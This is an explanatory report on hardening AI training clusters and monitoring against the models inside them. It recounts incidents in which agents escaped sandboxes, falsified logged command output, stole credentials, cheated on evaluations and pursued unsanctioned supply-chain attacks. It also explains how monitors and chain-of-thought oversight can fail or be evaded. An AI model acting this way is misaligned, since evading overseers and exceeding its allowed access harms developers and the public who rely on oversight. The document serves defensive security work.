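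*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the log of a machine that an attacker might later control. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine. For each log entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives at entry 5,000 finds only the current key. Because the hash can't be reversed, the intruder can't recover the earlier keys and forge codes for the first 4,999 entries. The trusted machine can regenerate all the keys and check the codes. The intruder can still delete entries from the end of the log or write false ones from then on. Regular contact with the trusted machine shortens the time that such a deletion could go unnoticed.

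Checking a long chain of hashes is slow because the auditor must follow every link. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges the hashes in a tree instead. Each entry is a leaf, each hash above the leaves combines the two below it, and the single hash at the top covers the whole log. To prove an entry is present, the log server supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path from that leaf to the top. For a log of 80 million events, the path has about 27 levels. The prototype's proof took 3 kilobytes, whereas a simple chain might require 800 megabytes. The server can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it. Auditors need to compare the top hashes they receive, because otherwise a dishonest server could show each of them a different log.

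These methods detect changes made after an entry is added to the log, but they cannot reveal an event that no program recorded. If the logging program receives false information, the chain preserves it and every check still passes.

### Attempts to falsify the record in July

The July attack on Hugging Face is a real example of false information at the source. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found alterations that made the recorded result of a command differ from what actually happened.

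The two statements may be compatible. The logs could have been intact, in that they accurately stored what the tools returned, while some of that output was false. METR's transcripts may also have differed from the records that OpenAI's graders and monitors read. Neither organisation settles the point, since METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking it was outside the agreed scope. If OpenAI means only that nobody edited the stored log, its assurance is little evidence that the log's contents were true.

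The agents' preparations for these small tests remained visible in the same transcripts, often with reasoning that stated their purpose. But METR's automatic search missed at least one agent that METR knew had done this, so the true number is probably higher than 96. METR also could not rule out larger falsifications that were harder to notice.

A second, independent record would help investigators detect when an agent has falsified the output of its own commands. The falsification does not change what a network device recorded about the agent's connections or what the control plane recorded about its permissions, so investigators can compare the records and look for contradictions. The second record has to come from a system the agent cannot control. In July, two agents gained control of the virtual machine under their sandbox, so a sensor on that machine alone might not have been enough.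 OpenAI's plan includes more sensors on host machines and common monitoring of networks, account permissions and the control plane.

### Graders that read the reasoning

Developers have also damaged their own oversight by mistake. Monitors of written reasoning depend on models stating their intentions. Suppose a model cheats in the same way in two rollouts but mentions it in its reasoning in only one. A grader that sees the reasoning might give that rollout a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. Training would then make the model less likely to mention cheating, without stopping it from cheating. In an experiment reported in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising models for thinking about cheating taught them to hide their intent and did not stop most of the misbehaviour. The company therefore recommended against putting strong pressure on the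 reasoning of advanced models.

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had seen this reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), anyway. It found the mistake after building a program to detect such cases and running it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account. Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research, graders had access to the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models.

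For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, Redwood's calculation assumes that up to 1.5% of rollouts were affected. OpenAI investigated whether this had made the reasoning less informative and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Graders with access to the reasoning disagreed with graders without access about as often as two graders without access disagreed when given slightly different instructions. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the measured properties changed little.

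Redwood mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about small effects in a very large run. Two graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. Redwood guesses that the whole run produced ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and 1.5% × 1% of that is 1.5 billion tokens. That could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly such pressure damages reasoning. Rare kinds of statements, such as admissions of wanting power, might also disappear sooner than the properties OpenAI tested. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed such statements at about 3%.

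Redwood's review doesn't include a comparable measurement for Anthropic's models. The share for those models is more than five times the 1.5% in the GPT-5.4 calculation, but the effect depends on both how often the graders could see the reasoning and how much it influenced the scores.

Access control could have prevented these mistakes, even though no attacker was involved. The developer can store the reasoning separately from the rest of the rollout, let the monitors read it, and block every program that computes reward from reading it. An accidental request from one of those programs would then fail with an error instead of changing the model. This would not protect the reasoning completely. Redwood points out that training on final answers can also change how a model reasons, and that new models often learn from the outputs of older ones, including any habit of leaving things out. It thinks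 either effect could matter more than the accidental grading.

### From an alert to a pause

OpenAI changed its alert rules after the July attack. It now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

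The second rule shifts the burden of proof. If it had applied to the alert of 27 June, staff would have had to pause the test they let continue. It would also have mattered on 19 July if OpenAI had treated that day's first alert, at 12:03 UTC, as severe. Staff would have known about the alert by 12:33 and paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents were reading the cluster's secrets.

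A large group of agents can still do a lot in an hour. In July, one such group posted an average of about 550 messages and files per hour. The rules also work only if people follow them. OpenAI had already published them by 20 September, when California alleges that a training run continued for two hours after an alert. In August, the company was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if staff did not answer a page. Automatic shutdown removes that delay, but every false alarm then interrupts expensive work, and developers may respond by raising the threshold for triggering it.

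OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face rests on a replay with the benefit of hindsight, which is easier than a live test. The agents in July wrote their reasoning without trying to hide it from this monitor, and agents that expected it might write differently. The replay also tests only whether the monitor recognises the activity, not whether the record would have reached the monitor, the page would have arrived, or staff would have stopped the run. A monitor can catch any past incident if its threshold is low enough, so the result means little without the number of false alarms it would have raised on ordinary work in the same week.

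A live drill would test the whole chain. The developer would stage a harmless violation without telling the responders when, and measure how long the run takes to stop. OpenAI plans automatic probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and these could serve as drills if they also test the responders. Many drills would be needed to show that the chain rarely fails. Passing 30 in a row would be good evidence against a 10% failure rate, because a chain that unreliable would do so only about 4% of the time. It would be weak evidence against a 1% failure rate, since such a chain would pass all 30 about 74% of the time.

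## Isolation, access limits and trusted hardware

A developer can limit the damage by responding quickly after an agent crosses a boundary. It can also make boundaries harder to cross and arrange its machines so that an agent gains little by crossing one. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 lists changes of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published the same month, describes what the company did after its models broke into real organisations during tests. A mistake in a third party's test environment had given the models access to the internet. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's own settings.

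### Virtual machines instead of containers

Containers on a machine share its kernel, and programs inside them request files, memory and network connections from it. Linux accepts several hundred kinds of request, and a flaw in how it handles any of them can let a program take control of the machine and every other container on it. OpenAI's agents used a kernel flaw to take over a machine on 19 July.

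A virtual machine runs its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs underneath, sharing out the real hardware and giving each virtual machine a few simple imitation devices, such as a disk and a network card. A model that takes over its kernel controls only that virtual machine, and needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the host. Hypervisors can also be small. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker, their open-source program for running lightweight virtual machines, had about 50,000 lines of code. It also depends on part of the Linux kernel, but it is still much closer than a whole kernel to the gate that Anderson wanted people to be able to check completely.

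OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this isolation also applies to software that a model's outputs could compromise. That would include a grader that opens files the model has written.

Virtual machines add less security if several sandboxes share one. On 9 July, agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so they could have accessed any passwords or other agents' work stored there. Virtual machines also don't protect the services that a sandbox contacts over the network. The agents escaped mainly through flaws in the package mirror, which they could have reached just as easily from a virtual machine.

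### Two layers of network rules

A network that denies access by default blocks every connection that no rule permits. Anthropic now applies this policy to all outgoing traffic from its clusters. In July, OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, and its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect. The agent then reached the internet through the mirror, which had access. OpenAI has since begun to isolate, restrict or replace every service that high-risk sandboxes can reach.

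It also applies the rules twice, once at the sandbox and again in the cluster's gateways and firewalls. In the earlier example, one in 100,000 of a million sandboxes had a faulty setting, which left ten open. If a second, independent layer fails at the same rate, the expected number falls to 0.0001, or one open sandbox in 10,000 such runs. Faulty settings seem to be common. When Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had made use of various sandbox misconfigurations, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

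The layers are independent only if code in the sandbox can't change either of them. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials created public load balancers, which direct internet traffic to internal machines. This potentially exposed part of OpenAI's infrastructure. The company has added controls to prevent a job or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

A fault in a shared component is more serious than a fault in one sandbox because it can affect every sandbox at once. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration of DNS, the service that looks up the addresses of websites. Nearly every machine uses DNS, and this one mistake was enough to give the model at least limited internet access. In August, OpenAI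 had described network controls under which a single compromise would not be enough for unauthorised internet access, but a misconfiguration is not strictly a compromise, and the company had only started to implement its new requirements.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. They should also have the model try to escape it first, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

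### Logins, keys and approvals

The agents' first message board depended on their shared login. A developer can issue a separate login for each rollout that only allows reading packages and expires when the rollout ends. The log will then also show which agent made each request. Such logins would have prevented the first board but not the second, which, according to OpenAI, agents built with requests that needed no login. To prevent the second, a developer has to set the mirror to reject changes from anyone who has not logged in. Giving each sandbox its own view of the mirror is safer still, because one agent's requests then leave nothing for another to find.

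OpenAI has also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time instead of only for a particular task. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, a check that Ray does not make by default.

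Some secrets should never be in a file. The key that agents stole on 13 July was still usable six days later because they had left a copy in storage. A hardware security module holds a key and signs with it but never releases it. An intruder with administrator rights could still request signatures from the module, but would have no copy of the key to leave for the next group of agents.

The trainer needs protection even from people and programs that are allowed to change it. Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after someone other than its author accepts it. If 100 accounts can each change the trainer, and an intruder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over each one in a given year, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If every change needs two accounts, the chance of getting enough accounts to make a change falls to about 0.46%. If the developer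 also cuts the number of accounts to 20, it falls to about 0.02%. These figures assume that each account is taken over independently, but an intruder who breaks the login system may get many at once.

The two-person rule has to cover settings files and emergency procedures, because a new learning rate in a settings file changes training as much as new code does. The rule also fails if the second person approves changes without reading them, which is likely where AI agents submit changes faster than people can review them. Anthropic automatically reviews infrastructure code before changes take effect. OpenAI's plan for its research infrastructure lists no two-person rule for the trainer, though the company may have an unpublished one. But OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which is relevant to its decision to resume testing on 7 July.

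### Signed builds

Signed builds protect against substitutions like the one in July, when agents replaced a trusted container image in the mirror. A build system turns reviewed source code into an image and signs the image's hash. Every machine checks the signature before it runs the image. The agents controlled the mirror but had no valid signature for their image, so a machine that made this check would not have run it.

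The signature shows where an image came from, but it does not show that the image is safe, because an intruder who controls the build system can have a malicious image signed. This is a realistic concern, since agents obtained access tokens for OpenAI's automatic build and test system on 19 July. One safeguard is to have a second build system, under different administrators, compile the same source, and then to compare the hashes of the two images. If the hashes differ, someone has tampered with one of the systems or the build is not exactly repeatable. Engineers first have to remove harmless causes of differences, such as dates that the compiler writes into its output.

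### Monitors with their own administrators

An intruder who gains administrator access to a training cluster can usually switch off every monitor that the cluster's administrators run. OpenAI's agents came close to this level of access in July, when they read the credentials of the monitoring tool's sensors.

Separate administration means that the monitors and logs run on their own machines, with their own login system, keys and staff. The training cluster can send records to them but cannot delete or change a record after it has arrived. A simple test is to list every account that can alter the trainer and every account that can silence the monitors. No person or agent should be on both lists, and no single password reset should be able to put someone on both. If both groups of administrators log in through one company-wide identity service, there is little real separation.

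OpenAI advises companies to assume that models may attack the security controls themselves, and to add further controls for that case. One such control that OpenAI is deploying is the tripwire, a decoy with no legitimate use, typically a false password in a configuration file. An agent that tries the password triggers an alarm, and there are few false alarms because no legitimate program needs the password. The alarm must go to a system that the agent does not control.

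### How a machine proves what it is running

All these measures rely on machines running the software that their operators think they are running. Remote attestation lets one machine check this about another:

1. As the machine starts, each program computes a hash of the next program before running it. A protected part of the hardware combines this hash with the value in a special register: new value = H(old value, hash of the next program). No command can set the register to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every program in the sequence.
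2. A second machine, the verifier, sends a random number. The hardware signs a report that contains the register's value, the random number and a public key that the running software has just created. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one.
3. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, and compares the register's value with a list of approved values.
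4. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts a secret with the public key from the report and sends it. Only the approved software can decrypt it.

The secret might be the key that decrypts a model's weights. Attestation is often part of confidential computing, in which the processor also encrypts a running virtual machine's memory so that even the host's administrator cannot read it. NVIDIA offers a version on its recent data-centre GPUs. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models, but did not state whether this includes confidential computing.

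To protect integrity, the verifier can release a key for signing checkpoints. If an intruder changes the minus sign in the weight-update rule to a plus, the trainer's hash changes and the verifier withholds the key. The trainer can still compute bad weights, but it can't sign them, and other machines reject unsigned checkpoints. This works only if the measured software includes the settings, the data loader and any code the trainer loads later.

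Attestation proves which software started on genuine hardware, but that software can still have flaws. OpenAI's package mirror was approved software, and an attestation report on it would have matched the approved value in June while agents were exploiting a flaw in it. Agents also installed add-on programs after the service had started, which a measurement at boot would not have recorded. Attestation also doesn't cover the data that approved software processes, so a correct trainer will still learn from a false reward.

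Encrypted memory can hinder defenders as well as intruders. A sensor on the host can't read the memory of a protected virtual machine, so the monitoring has to be part of the approved software. Anyone who can edit the list of approved values can approve a malicious trainer, so that list needs two-person approval and separate administrators at least as much as the trainer does.

### Attacks with a device on the memory wires

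Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 weakened these guarantees. Each used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory chips.

Battering RAM, by researchers in Belgium and Britain, used a device that cost about $50 to get past protections from both Intel and AMD. The device behaved normally while the machine started, so it passed the checks, and later interfered with memory. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed the memory traffic, and obtained the key that a machine uses to sign its reports under Intel's SGX. Both attacks used servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. TEE.fail, by largely the same team as WireTap, extended the approach to the newer DDR5 and to current Intel and AMD systems for less than $1,000. The researchers could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs. Intel and AMD responded that these products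 do not promise to prevent physical attacks.

A model in a data centre can't attach a device to a server itself, so it would have to persuade, pay or deceive someone with access. This is a real obstacle, because guards and cameras work against that person as they would against any thief. But people inside AI companies do sometimes work for others. A Reuters report in The Indian Express describes the October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. No court has ruled on the charge, which concerns an office, not a data centre.

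An attacker does not always need the developer's own machine. Someone who extracts the signing key from any genuine server, including one bought second-hand, may be able to use it to sign false reports about software running elsewhere. A verifier that accepts reports from every genuine chip would accept these too. Developers can largely prevent this by recording the identities of the chips they installed and rejecting reports from all others.

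Some attacks on these systems need no physical access. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed a flaw that let an administrator of an AMD server load altered microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, and undermine AMD's protection for virtual machines. AMD released a fix. OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights on a host on 19 July, so if the attacker is a model already inside the network, slow installation of such updates is probably a greater danger than a device on the memory wires.

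### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for the security of AI developers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The paper identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, estimates which attackers could carry out each one, and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

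| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Approximate resources of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
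| 5 | The same agencies, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues' recommendations for reaching the higher levels include keeping the weights on a small number of closely controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and adopting confidential computing. Practice has sometimes fallen far short of this. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers will probably confine them increasingly to data centres.

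Later work has concentrated on level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper, presents the first revision of a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. It calls for requirements that suit AI work specifically, preserve productivity and allow for updates. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed a parallel set of five levels, also aimed at secrecy, for the methods and know-how behind AI systems. These levels are based on 44 ways to obtain that knowledge.

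Unlike a thief, a model trying to alter its own training starts with an account in a sandbox, doesn't have to take any data out, and may have thousands of copies working at once. This makes it hard to place on RAND's scale of people, months and dollars. Some measures against theft still work against it. The comparison below is based on how each measure works and is not part of RAND's scale.

| Measure | Against theft of the weights | Against a model that alters its own training |
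|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Strong, because a full copy takes too long to send | None |
| Encrypted storage of weights | Strong while the key is safe | Weak alone, because an intruder can restore an older encrypted checkpoint |
| Background checks on staff | Useful | Only against people who might help the model |
| Fewer accounts with standing access | Useful | Useful, because there are fewer logins to steal |
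| Network closed by default | Strong | Useful if the rules also separate sandboxes from graders and the trainer |
| Two-person approval and signed builds | Limited | Strong |
| Attestation with signed checkpoints | Limited, unless it also controls the key to the weights | Strong against altered code, none against flaws in approved code |

A developer could therefore score well on protection against theft by using measures from the top of the table, yet remain vulnerable to its own model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* treats the two problems together, defining the aim of security as preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of the company's models. An outsider could not use either of RAND's two scales to judge a company's progress in preventing sabotage and manipulation.

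### What the hardening cost

OpenAI paused work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. Right after the July intrusion, it stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. On 7 August it paused work on Astra, its next major model, wherever the controls fell short of a new standard. On 18 August it announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold then, and resumed on 28 August according to *Path to Astra*, a company post from September.

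OpenAI paused training a second time after the escape of 20 September. During the pause, it fixed flaws and barred internet access, and it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted at most eleven days.

The new monitoring needs ongoing compute, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between jobs. The share of total compute is smaller when inference is only part of a job. For example, if running the model accounts for 60% of the compute in a training run, and OpenAI monitors all of it, the overhead is 12% of the run's compute. Investigating the July attack was expensive. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the compute alone cost $4 million to $15 million, according to its article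 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but the actual amount is unknown.

Both companies also moved staff. In August, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic began in April. It redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August.

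### Speed and security inside the companies

OpenAI staff disagree about whether the company should have accepted such drawbacks earlier. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), describes emails in which two employees warned executives, months before the July attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures.

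Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that such complaints went back to before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Some employees left talks with leaders and the board believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Three of the five said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes, and that researchers often modified these tools without any security testing. If this is accurate, it may help explain how a sandbox could acquire faults that nobody had approved.

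OpenAI's spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. She cited its recent actions as evidence that the security programme works. OpenAI also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly, which doesn't contradict the three people's account of the past. It said its most sensitive work, including model weights, is outside the main code repository that many employees can read.

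Most of the critics are anonymous, and people who lost an argument inside a company may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. The emails are better evidence because they were written before the attack and the New York Times saw them. But they don't show that the measures the two employees wanted would have stopped the attack.

There is also a case for speed, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that under such competition AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security". He was describing their incentives, which explain the executives' reply but don't justify it. Hardening also delays safety research, which needs the same clusters. OpenAI acknowledged this indirectly when it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to its new environments.

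The summer's events weakened the argument that security takes too much time, because OpenAI lost the time anyway, without warning, while preparing a major release. On 2 November, the company answered Reuters' questions with a promise of more work. The next day, Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) quoted its plans for another internal security sprint and for rewards of up to $172,000 to outsiders who find exceptional flaws. But starting early doesn't guarantee security either. Anthropic had diverted its engineers to security three months before it disclosed its incidents, but that effort had largely left out evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, which is where its models got out.

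## AI as attacker, author and defender of the infrastructure

Training clusters need more hardening as the models inside them get better at breaking security, and models improved quickly at this in 2026. Models also write much of the software that developers run, and developers increasingly use them to find and fix its flaws.

### How well models break into networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can attack networks by having them try to take over simulated ones, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company that would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. By May, a newer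 version had completed it in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI cautioned that these ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

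AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the American security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Office work, administration and research have separate domains, administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the machines run automatic protection software. Nobody deliberately built a route through the network for an attacker to find. The model started without a login and had to gain administrator control of the research domain.

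Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports results that AISI published on 1 December 2026 for its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve runs are enough to show a high success rate, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

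The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, some Windows protections were off too, and no staff were watching the network. A setup error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

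The setup error matters less for a training cluster than for a company that mainly wants to keep outsiders out, because the model already runs code inside the cluster's network.

### Escaping from containers

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) tested container escape, a narrower skill that matters more for training. In each of 18 tasks, a model had a command line inside a container with a known type of weakness and had to read a file on the host machine. Each model made five attempts per task. In the first results, from March 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their attempts. They succeeded 40% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty and never on the two hardest levels.

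Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved every task at least once. It had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times that of the earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates how much better it is. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding after the model's own actions. On a real cluster, such a crash would end the attempt and attract attention.

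The researchers had deliberately added the weaknesses, nobody monitored the containers, and the test didn't cover escapes from virtual machines. The results support Wiz's advice not to rely on containers alone, but they don't measure how likely an escape is from a fully patched, correctly configured container.

| Test | Best result | What resembles a training cluster | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
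| The Last Ones, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | The attacker starts inside the network | No defensive tools and no responders |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | 12 of 12 attempts | The attacker starts inside a hardened network with no planted route | Windows office machines, no cloud services and no responders |
| Container escape, spring 2026 | Every task solved within five attempts | The containers and cluster software are of the kind that sandboxes use | Planted flaws, no barrier of virtual machines to cross and no monitoring |

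None of these tests includes people who respond to alerts. The July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI involved such people, but agents still reached a cluster's control plane.

In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level it had given to no earlier model. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, so the later result from AISI is more independent support for the classification.

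High scores can also come from cheating. In earlier AISI tests, each of the five models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure during a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they could not solve their task.

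### Models as authors of the code

A model that writes software can compromise it without breaking in. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and neither shows how much of the code belongs to the trainer, the graders or the monitors.

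METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally. According to a summary by the law firm Akerman, the agents had permissions and oversight comparable to an employee's. None of the four set strict limits on all agents or required human review, though one gave its agents separate logins with tailored access.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June mainly examined whether agents could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. Agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to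 check, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. Any participating company could have withdrawn silently, and each could redact information about itself. METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust within months, and the assessment ended half a year before OpenAI released Astra, so the finding that agents could not make them highly robust is the part most likely to be out of date.

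Planting a flaw in code requires much less of an agent than setting up a robust rogue deployment. One accepted change remains after the agent's session ends, and others may copy it. Models have already tried something similar without being asked. In 2026, AISI disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people install) during cyber testing. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra pursued such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

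### Thompson's compiler

Reading the source code does not always reveal such an attack. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, which is itself a program that developers usually build with its own previous version. The attack takes three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a hidden password.
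2. The attacker adds a second rule, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both rules into the result.
3. The attacker builds and installs this compiler, then deletes both rules from its source code.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But the installed compiler still puts the hidden password into every login program it compiles, and both rules into every new compiler built from the clean source. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects someone who uses untrusted tools. He had first read about the idea in a US Air Force review of an early operating system.

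In 2005, David Wheeler published a reply, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which tests the suspect compiler (A) with a second, unrelated compiler (B).

| Step | What the developer does | What an honest A would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compiles A's source code with B | A new compiler that behaves like A, though its machine code differs because B translates differently |
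| 2 | Compiles A's source code again, with the compiler from step 1 | A compiler with the same machine code as A |
| 3 | Compares the result of step 2 with A, bit by bit | No difference |

The files should match because two compilers that behave identically produce identical output from the same source. A difference means that A contains something its source does not, or that the build is not exactly repeatable. B can have other faults, as long as it does not carry the same trick for A's source. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and each additional compiler the developer uses makes this harder.

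Wheeler's method proves that a program matches its source code, but somebody still has to know that the source is harmless. When one model writes the code and another approves it, matching files show only that the compiler correctly translated code that no person has read. An AI author would not need Thompson's trick, because it could leave a visible flaw in the source and make it look like an ordinary mistake.

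Thompson's loop has a counterpart in AI development. A model that writes training software influences its successor, which then writes the next version of that software. If the first model uses the software to plant a behaviour, deleting the bad code won't remove the behaviour from a successor that has already learned it. This loop is less reliable than Thompson's because training passes on a behaviour only approximately, whereas a compiler copies its rules exactly.

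A developer can also borrow Wheeler's idea by having two unrelated models each write the weight-update code from the same specification. The two programs should then produce the same weights from the same batch, apart from rounding. Comparing the weights catches flaws that only one model introduced. But programmers working independently often make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, written separately by students, on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Models that learned from much of the same code may make the same mistakes even more often.

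People can still read the changes that matter most. Suppose agents submit 10,000 changes a week, and 100 of them affect the trainer, the graders, the monitors or the access rules. If one of the 10,000 is malicious, staff who read 100 at random have a 1% chance of seeing it. Staff who read the 100 sensitive changes instead will see it if it is among them, although they may not recognise it as malicious.

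### What AI does for defenders

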